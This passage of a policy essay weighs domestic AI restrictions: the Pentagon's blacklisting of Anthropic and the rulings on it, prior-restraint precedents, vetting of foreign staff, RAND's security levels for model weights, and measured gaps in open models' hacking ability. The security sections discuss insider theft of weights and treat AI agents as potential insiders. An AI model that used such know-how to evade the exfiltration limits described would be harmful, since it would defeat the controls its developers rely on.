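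A restriction can also reduce a country's lead without helping its rival at all, if it slows the country's own developers more. Suppose that the leader is six months ahead and that both sides would normally make 24 months of progress in the next two years. The percentages below are invented:

| Effect of the restriction | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
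| Leader 5% slower, rival 10% slower | 22.8 months | 21.6 months | 7.2 months |
| Leader 10% slower, rival 5% slower | 21.6 months | 22.8 months | 4.8 months |
| Leader 10% slower, rival 5% faster | 21.6 months | 25.2 months | 2.4 months |

A government that imposes restrictions to stay ahead should worry about the outcome in the second row as well as the third. A ban on foreign engineers could easily produce the second, because it immediately takes skilled people away from the leader's projects, while the rival loses only what those people would have leaked. If some of them then go to work for the rival, the result is closer to the third row.

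Supporters can reply that slower growth is sometimes worth accepting. This reply is convincing if the aim is to prevent misuse. In the second row, both countries reach a dangerous capability later than they otherwise would, so hospitals and software makers have more time to prepare, even though the leader is less far ahead. The reply is much less convincing for a government whose main aim is to beat its rival.

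## The case that restrictions give governments unchecked power

Restrictions work best while only a few companies can build a dangerous model, but that is also when officials can most easily abuse them. An official can pressure one of six firms with a private letter, whereas pressuring an industry of ten thousand requires general rules that all the firms can read and challenge. If the evidence is also secret and the law lets officials decide what counts as a threat, outsiders cannot tell whether the government is preventing a leak, punishing a critic or helping a favoured company.

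The American order of June 2026 had all of these features. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* soon noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, and that it was unclear why only Anthropic had received one. Bloomberg published the order four days later, but according to Harvard Law Review, the text did not explain which military intelligence uses the two models made possible.

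Officials can use the same discretion to reward companies. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an essay on the executive order of 2 June, notes that the order sets no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who see a new model first and no limit on the length of their head start. A large developer might welcome this, since it could keep smaller rivals out. The essay argues that the administration uses its control over such access to "reward allies, punish enemies, and set rules". For AI models this was a prediction, and the essay gives no case of officials denying a company trusted status for political reasons.

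### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Better evidence of punishment comes from a dispute that began before the June order. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, for which it argued Claude was not reliable enough. Both restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the model.

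Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February 2026 and gave it until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

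The supply chain label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and noted that the government had never applied the label to a domestic company before (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*).

The dispute behind this restriction was about what the American military could do with a model it already had, not about proliferation. The designation did not stop Anthropic from selling Claude abroad or require the company to guard its weights better. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and, by an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, did not call the models insecure. His threat to compel the company to supply Claude is also hard to explain if he thought it might sabotage the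 military.

A military may reasonably not want a supplier that sets conditions on how it fights, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another one. But the Pentagon could have done that by ending its contracts, without telling a company that makes aircraft parts to stop using Claude to answer customers' emails.

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. Lin ruled on the first law on 27 August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after they had already taken two of the three measures Anthropic was challenging. Government lawyers had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their only remaining claim was that they could not trust Anthropic, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that officials had wanted "to make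 a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them. She held that this was unlawful retaliation for speech, and that the company should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage a system, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, reports that two of the three judges decided that manipulation does not require a bad motive. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that this reading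 makes a contractor a security risk simply for being willing to enforce terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough to justify the designation. Every frontier model is unpredictable, so if those grounds are enough, officials can designate any developer simply by distrusting it.

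The courts disagree about the constitution as well. Lin found violations of Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, while the D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under either the act or the constitution (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still undecided in late November, so the second designation remained in force.

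### The suit over the June order

Unlike Anthropic's case, which has produced rulings, the suit against the June 2026 order ended without one. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

Congress has exempted export control decisions from the general law under which courts overturn unreasonable decisions by federal agencies, so a challenger such as Legion has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the constitution. Legion claimed that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and a law on emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The emergency law does not allow controls on "informational materials",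 and Legion argued that these include Fable. But the Commerce Department had relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which, as Harvard Law Review notes, has no such limit.

The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore never decided whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it.

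American courts can sometimes rule on a measure that has already ended, if it is likely to recur and was too brief to litigate. But somebody has to keep the suit going, and a customer that has regained access to a model has little reason to pay for that. A developer may not want to sue officials whose cooperation it needs for its next release.

### Publishing a training method

The Constitution protects researchers more strongly when they want to publish. Suppose a professor in Michigan discovers how to train a frontier model with a third of the usual chips, and officials want to keep the method from China.

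The government could ask a judge to forbid publication, which would be a prior restraint. In 1971 the US Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test of direct, immediate and irreparable harm comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in that case.

Eight years later, in March 1979, federal judge Robert Warren decided that an article about the hydrogen bomb met the test, and he barred *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, from printing it. The article, by Howard Morland, explained how the bomb works and drew only on unclassified sources. Warren accepted that nobody could build a bomb from the article alone, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would violate important rights, while wrongly ruling against the government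 could lead to nuclear annihilation. Some of the evidence was secret. The magazine's lawyers needed security clearance to read it and could not discuss it with their clients.

The injunction lasted six months. In September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in its November issue. No appeals court ruled on Warren's decision, so it carries little weight as precedent.

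Officials could cite Warren's ruling in a case against the Michigan professor, because her method would also help another country develop something dangerous faster. They would probably lose. Warren relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically restricts information about nuclear weapons, and Congress has passed no such law for AI. The harm is also less direct. A foreign developer would need chips, data and months of work to use the method, and most of what it built would be harmless. The government would have a stronger case against a paper that explained how to get a released model to design a pathogen.

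The government can much more easily silence a researcher who applies for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret under the Invention Secrecy Act. No judge has to approve the order beforehand. It lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can claim compensation, but if she disobeys, she can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years.

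About 6,000 of these orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to patent office figures published by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. Many cover work that the government paid for, but officials can also impose them on private inventions. In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, received an order covering an encryption device he had designed. Officials withdrew it within a few months, after he and his university protested publicly. The Michigan professor can avoid the problem by publishing her method without applying for a patent, as many AI researchers do.

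Davida's order was part of a longer dispute over cryptography that resembles the present one over AI. For decades, the National Security Agency (NSA) had dominated research on secret codes. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. The next year, an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the main professional body for electrical engineers that its conferences on the subject might break arms export rules.

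The Justice Department's own lawyers concluded in 1978 that requiring licences for cryptography research was unconstitutional. In the early 1980s, a panel of academics and officials settled on a voluntary system in which authors sent their papers to the NSA before publication but could ignore its advice. This system was much like today's voluntary reviews of AI models.

Encryption software was still under export control in the early 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence, and in 1995 he sued. In a passage quoted by Mark and Scher, he argued that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm" or present it at conferences. A district judge agreed in 1996 that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint.

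In May 1999, an appeals panel upheld a lower court judge's decision by two votes to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, so the Constitution protects it as speech. The judges objected in particular to the approval procedure, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions and provided no court review.

The appeals court then agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's decision. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government changed its rules so that people could post encryption source code online if they notified officials. The case went back to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. His victory is therefore not binding on other courts, as Mark and Scher point out. The lawsuits were only part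 of the reason for the rule change, alongside pressure from industry and the spread of encryption abroad.

The professor has a better precedent in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The appeals court that covers Michigan held in that case that the Constitution protects encryption source code, though it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. Today's export rules also exempt published research, which would include her paper. To stop her, the Commerce Department would have to narrow that exemption and then defend the change in court.

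A researcher at an AI company has much less protection in practice, because her employer can forbid her to publish. Officials who want to keep a method secret need only persuade the company. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce a private business into suppressing someone's speech. But the researcher would have to prove coercion, and a company that expects the government to review its next model may cooperate without any threat. Mark and Scher add that judges may give commercial research weaker protection than academic work.

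### Leaving the country

Travel restrictions interfere with a different right, the freedom to leave any country, including one's own. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, protects this freedom for everyone. A government can limit it to protect national security, but only if the limits are set by law, necessary, and consistent with the treaty's other rights.

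In 1999, the UN committee that monitors the treaty said that any restriction under the exception must be proportionate and the least intrusive way of achieving its purpose, and that the law cannot give officials unlimited discretion. It also said that a government may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets, an example that closely fits AI researchers.

China's travel approvals would very probably fail this test. China could cite its 2012 exit and entry law, which lets central government departments stop citizens whose departure may endanger national security. But officials have published no criteria for the approvals and reportedly choose people by their strategic importance, which is even broader than holding a secret. Extending the requirement to a researcher's children is harder still to justify. Order 841 does better because its grounds are public and all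 require some wrongdoing, though an exit ban with no stated end would be hard to call proportionate.

China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. Signing only obliges a country not to defeat the treaty's purpose, so a researcher whom officials stop at Beijing airport cannot rely on Article 12, which protects the right to leave any country. She could challenge an exit ban in a Chinese court, but those courts answer to the Communist Party.

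The United States ratified the treaty in 1992 but declared that people could not sue under it in American courts, so Americans have to rely on their own constitution. The Supreme Court's two main passport cases support different conclusions. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the State Department had refused the painter Rockwell Kent a passport because of his alleged communist links. The court held that the freedom to travel is part of the liberty the constitution protects, and that Congress had not given the department power to refuse passports because of people's beliefs or associations.

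In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the US Supreme Court allowed the State Department to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was travelling the world to expose American spies, without giving him a prior hearing. No statute explicitly authorised the revocation, but the court found that Congress had long accepted the department's power to withhold passports on security grounds.

After *Kent*, an American government could not easily stop AI engineers from leaving the country because of their profession or opinions. *Agee* would help it stop an engineer who was going abroad to hand over secret training methods, if it could show that serious damage was likely. The outcome would be harder to predict in a case between these two, such as that of an engineer who accepts a job at a Chinese developer and promises to reveal nothing.

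### Emergencies, deference and a better statute

The main argument for giving officials broad powers is that dangers from AI can appear faster than Congress can legislate, so officials who had to wait for a law on each new danger would usually act too late. The June order came three days after the release of Fable 5. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described Congress that month as frozen on AI ahead of the midterm elections, despite a bipartisan safety bill in the House.

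Judges also have good reasons to defer to officials on security. They have less access to intelligence, they cannot easily test a model, and a mistake in a developer's favour could lead to deaths. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation, it compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* defended the judges' caution.

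These reasons are stronger for judgements about facts, such as whether a foreign spy agency could exploit a jailbreak, than for interpreting laws, which judges do better than generals. The April comparison also leaves out every other AI company, all of which have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses the Pentagon.

Congress could let the government act quickly and still make that power harder to abuse. The judges in Bernstein's case objected to missing standards, deadlines and court review, and a new law could supply all three. For example, the Commerce Department might suspend access to a model for 14 days on its own authority. To extend the suspension, it would have to convince a judge with access to the classified evidence that the model exceeded a danger threshold that applied equally to every developer. The developer's lawyers would need security clearances to respond.

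Under such a law, officials could still have sent the June letter. But by 26 June they would have had to show a judge the jailbreak, and Anthropic could have argued that weaker models found the same flaws. The judge might well have agreed with the government, but the decision would have rested on evidence that both sides could test.

The wording of the law would matter a great deal, because the Supply Chain Security Act already gives an excluded company 60 days to take its case to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The act also normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond, but the Pentagon declared the matter urgent and blacklisted Anthropic immediately. The court then read "risk" broadly enough to include a disagreement over contract terms. A better law would require evidence that a company is likely to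 leak or sabotage something, and would limit how long officials can cite urgency to skip the hearing.

It would also help if the people who assess a model were independent of the officials in a dispute with its developer. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent testing authority. That authority would need to hire the kind of experts the government has been losing. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the bodies responsible for the new reviews, has lost a third of its staff under the current administration.

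## The case for vetting and security instead of exclusion

A company can protect its most dangerous assets without shutting out its foreign staff. Few employees need to copy a model's weights or test it for knowledge of weapons. The company can vet those few closely, limit what any of them can do alone, and let most of its engineers work much as before. These safeguards also protect against disloyal Americans, whom a ban on foreigners would miss.

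### How a technology control plan works

Defence contractors, chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have employed foreign specialists alongside controlled technology for decades. They use a *technology control plan*, a written set of procedures for who may see the technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department's guidance lists six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel, in Just Security, adapt these plans to frontier developers. Their version amounts to five steps:

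1. The company sorts its assets by how much harm their loss or misuse could do. Raw weights and unreleased models rank above a model that the public already uses.
2. It sorts jobs by which of those assets they involve.
3. It checks the people in each group, more deeply where their access is more dangerous, and judges them by their contacts and conduct rather than their nationality.
4. It logs what employees ask its internal models and what the models answer.
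5. If a foreign employee's job still involves controlled technology, the company applies for a licence.

The check on contacts comes from American arms export rules. Screeners look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, or business ties.

An AI company has to log the questions employees ask its internal models and the answers they receive. An aircraft maker can record who opens a stored drawing, but an internal model can produce controlled information that nobody had stored, so a record of opened files would miss it. Logging questions and answers also deters misuse and gives the company evidence if it has to report a violation.

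### Three employees

Three invented foreigners work for an AI company in San Francisco. Asha, an Indian citizen, builds a spreadsheet tool with a model already on sale. Luc, a French citizen, questions unreleased models to find out whether they could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Mei, a Chinese citizen, runs the servers that hold the weights and could copy them. Under a plan like Khawam and Schnabel's, they would face roughly these conditions:

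| Employee | Checks | Limits at work | Export licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Immigration status and official lists of restricted people | No access to weights or unreleased models | Not for this work |
| Luc | The same, plus a review of his foreign contacts | The company logs his questions and the model's answers | Possibly, if the answers contain controlled technology |
| Mei | The same as Luc, plus a detailed questionnaire, a review of her finances and loyalties, and continuous monitoring | She can't copy weights without a colleague's approval | Probably not for the weights, since the government rescinded the rule that would have controlled them |

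*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by an industry task force, sorts staff into five grades. If Mei were in the top grade, the company would interview her and her referees and screen her again every 13 months. She would report foreign contacts, tell her employer before travelling and accept some restrictions after leaving the job. She could enter the most sensitive rooms only with another authorised person. Unlike a researcher on China's approval lists, she would not need the state's permission to travel.

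The draft is stricter on ordinary staff like Asha than Khawam and Schnabel's plan is. Even people in the lowest grade would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for government security clearances, and the company would screen them again every 18 months.

### Help from the government

A private company can check a candidate's references and public records, but only the government can search its intelligence files. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. These may include sharing intelligence about threats, staging mock attacks, protecting data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

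The memorandum contains only those four words on vetting AI companies' staff. It sets no standard for the checks and does not mention foreign employees. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in its summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, that the partnerships are voluntary. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued on 30 November, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, that Washington should take responsibility for these companies' security instead of leaving it to them as a business decision.

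Mitch and colleagues had already described three ways in which the government could vet AI staff:

- It could extend security clearances to people in sensitive jobs, with a full investigation and continuous monitoring. Only American citizens are eligible, so this would not help Asha, Luc or Mei.
- It could run parts of the investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence agencies, and give the company the findings. This might cover foreigners, but it would need new legal powers and a new programme.
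- It could compare names that companies submit with security databases and return a simple pass or fail. Port workers already go through a similar check. Chemical plants once did the same for their staff, and the programme found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

A database check is the simplest form of vetting, but it finds only people the government already suspects. Security clearances involve a deeper investigation but take a long time. The agency that handles them had a substantial backlog in 2025, and in the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) called the process too slow for the AI industry.

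California law makes private vetting harder. Most frontier developers have their headquarters there, and the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone. The employer must describe the inquiry to the candidate in writing, get written permission, and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. A spy could use the report to learn what investigators know.

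Just Security suggests two ways around this. The government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access, or Congress could override the state's procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs. Other state laws would still apply. California employers can't ask about criminal history on an initial job application, and Thiergart and colleagues list the legality of monitoring staff in California and Illinois as an open question.

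### RAND's five security levels

Vetting makes a company less likely to give a disloyal person access to its weights. Other security measures limit what that person can do with the access. RAND (2024) set out five levels of protection for weights after interviewing 32 experts and listing 38 methods of theft, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND estimated which attackers could use each method, then generally assigned each safeguard to the lowest level at which it would be needed. Each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it. The table's example for level 5 comes from Thiergart and colleagues.

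| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | More than a password to log in |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff use the weights through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
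| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A network with no outside connections |

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at security level 2, although it does not include them among the attackers that level should stop. At level 3, a company gives fewer people access to the model weights and makes its software harder to misuse. An engineer can then run experiments on a model without being able to steal it.

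Limiting outgoing data is useful because model weights are so large. A model with 2.8 trillion weights takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. If the hardware lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 280 days to remove all the weights, even with a valid password and nobody watching. A popular chatbot sends its users far more than 10 gigabytes a day, so such a tight limit suits a model that the company uses only for its own research.

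Know-how is much harder to protect than model weights because it can leak in a conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the security levels to training methods and lists 44 ways to steal them. Many engineers need to know these methods to do their work, so a company can't limit them to a few heavily vetted people, as it can with the weights.

### How far developers have got

Developers don't announce which security level they have reached. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. She thought that a few might have started on level 4 and that some were much further behind. The estimate is 18 months old, and security may have improved a good deal since.

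Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only security level 2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Level 2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders.

The task force behind the level 5 draft wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work, but this does not commit their companies to it. According to MATS, an AI safety training programme, the team is building mock level 5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

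That schedule may be too slow. The draft is mainly for a developer close to automating its own research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. Some of the work has to start before an emergency, because chip makers need years to add new security features and a secure building takes a long time to construct. Level 5 could also slow research. Thiergart warns that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

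### What vetting can miss

Supporters of tougher restrictions can object that vetting covers only a person's past. Mei might pass every check in March, and a foreign intelligence officer might threaten her brother in June. With 13 months between screenings, the company might not check her again until the following April. Continuous monitoring would probably miss the threat too, since it would leave no trace in criminal or financial records. RAND lists extortion and bribery among the ways to steal weights.

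A lie detector test would not reliably fill this gap. Scher notes that the CIA and the NSA require all their staff to take one, but that scientists have not established that the tests work for screening.

Rules that require two people's approval are a better answer because they don't depend on spotting who has changed sides. Suppose ten people can copy the weights and each has a 1% chance of becoming compromised in a given year. If any of them can act alone, theft requires one compromised person, and the chance that there is at least one is 9.6%. If copying takes two people, at least two must be compromised, and the chance of that is 0.4%. The 1% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the risks are independent. A state that can threaten one employee's family may be able to threaten another's, so the real benefit could be smaller.

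Background checks also don't apply to AI agents, which do a growing share of developers' research, because an agent has no finances or foreign contacts to investigate. Thiergart argues that companies should treat these agents as a new kind of insider. A limit on outgoing data would restrict an agent as much as it restricts Mei.

Private vetting may also be too weak against the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether companies can vet people well enough without the government's help.

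### When vetting becomes exclusion

Vetting can still shut out some foreigners, especially Chinese citizens. If Mei applied for Luc's job, the company would probably have to turn her down. A weapons test can produce information that falls under the arms export rules, and the government's policy under those rules is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security accepts that companies may have to keep some employees out of such tests altogether. Mei could then be trusted with the model's weights but not allowed to ask the model certain questions.

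Under the ordinary export rules, the company could at least apply for a licence for Mei, but an employer that wants to fill a job quickly may prefer a citizen of a partner country who doesn't need one.

Judging people by their contacts is also less neutral than it sounds. If Mei visits her parents in Chengdu every year and phones them each week, she has regular travel to China and continuing contact with its citizens. Luc can do the same with his parents in Lyon without raising concern. The company can reasonably look more closely at Mei's circumstances, but if it refuses people for family ties alone, it has banned most Chinese citizens without saying so.

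*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends examining social media, drug and alcohol use and employment history as well as finances and foreign contacts. Each item gives an investigator another reason to reject someone, and many of these items have little to do with spying.

A company can also wrongly flag fewer employees by checking only those with the most dangerous access. Suppose two of its 1,000 employees are spies, and a deep background check catches 80% of spies but wrongly flags 5% of innocent people. If the company checks everyone, it can expect to flag about 50 innocent employees and one or two spies. If it checks only the 20 people with the most dangerous access, it can expect to flag about one innocent person. It would miss a spy in an ordinary job, but that spy would have much less to steal.

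Someone the company wrongly flags needs a way to correct the mistake. The right under California law to a copy of the report helps, though it hinders counterintelligence. If the government instead keeps the evidence and sends only a recommendation, Mei could lose her job without learning why, and the June memorandum gives her no right she could enforce in court. Congress could let her appeal to an independent reviewer cleared to see the evidence. While she waited, the company could move her to work like Asha's.

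## Whether capability held by few developers can be contained

Supporters of restriction have to show both that few developers have a dangerous capability and that the others would take a long time to reach it on their own. If forty companies have the capability, no government can watch them all, and if the next company is six weeks away, restriction protects only a short lead. The evidence from late 2026 supports the claim that few developers have such capabilities much better than the claim that others would take a long time to reach them.

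### Who is at the frontier, and who has the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score for each model. In May 2026, at least four American companies had scores close together at the top. OpenAI's best model scored about 159, and the best from Google, Anthropic and Meta scored 155 to 157. Several Chinese companies scored slightly lower, with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 just under 152 and models from Alibaba and Z.ai at about 150. These scores are imprecise. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which overlaps with the ranges of the American models above it.

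Computing power is more concentrated, even between the two leading countries. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts US computing power at nine times China's. Dan Wang's November essay in Freedom Frequency, *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven times.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch, compared Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They used satellite images of Horinger's cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers could draw, and Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled the buildings. They estimated that Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit for AI chips, which is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to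 141,000, and the upper figure is about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

At least one Chinese site is probably larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another data centre in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may be using, at 123,000 H100-equivalents, and projects that it will reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. That would be about a third of Colossus 2's current capacity.

Comparing sites by location also understates what Chinese developers can use, because they rent chips abroad. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a report that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia chip access through data centres outside China, which played a vital role in training Kimi K3. Since 19 November, data centres in Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, have needed an American licence to run advanced chips for Chinese customers. Those already doing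 so have 90 days to get one. Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia, and Alibaba has warned that the rule could affect its expansion plans, according to Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

This rule is aimed at foreign companies, so it isn't a domestic restriction, but it affects how much a domestic restriction can achieve. If Chinese developers lose their rented chips, they will depend more on Huawei, whose yearly output provides about a 25th as much computing power as Nvidia's, by the estimate of Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

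### How far behind the others are

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's score on a test and counting how many months earlier a closed model first did as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of these counts. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 tests, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses an index that combines several tests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute. Wang compares American developers with Chinese ones instead of closed models with open ones.

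| Date | What the estimate covers | Gap in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 | Epoch AI |
| Probably early 2026 | Tests with public questions | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Probably early 2026 | Tests with private questions | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
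| August 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 | Semafor |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| November 2026 | American and Chinese developers | 6–9 | Freedom Frequency |

Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so a model may score higher on them than its real ability warrants. That would explain why open models look so much further behind on private tests. Open models may also be weaker in some subjects than others.

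A gap measured in months also doesn't show how far the leaders have since advanced. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the combined index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60. Nobody knew then how long an open model would take to reach 60. Epoch put the average gap for May at four months, or 8 points on its scale. But 8 points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

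All these methods date a capability from when outsiders could test it. If a developer keeps a finished model to itself for three months, its real lead is three months longer than the table shows.

The trend in the gap is also disputed. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to a narrowing under chip controls, and this probably happened up to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around then, and Epoch's overall figure rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

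Hacking figures matter most to a government worried about hacking, but even these leave out a lot. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot was about to release. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network, apparently The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts. An open model therefore completed the attack about three months after Mythos Preview, the first closed model to do so.

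K3 was much less reliable, though, than the strongest closed models, which succeeded six or seven times in ten. In another test, on 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, K3 never managed to run code of its own choice. The best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them.

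Poor reliability gives a target only limited protection, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, although each failure gives defenders another chance to notice. Open models have also improved since July. Epoch reports that in October, Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. An American restriction on access to American models would not affect access to GLM-5.3.

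### How capability spreads when nobody travels

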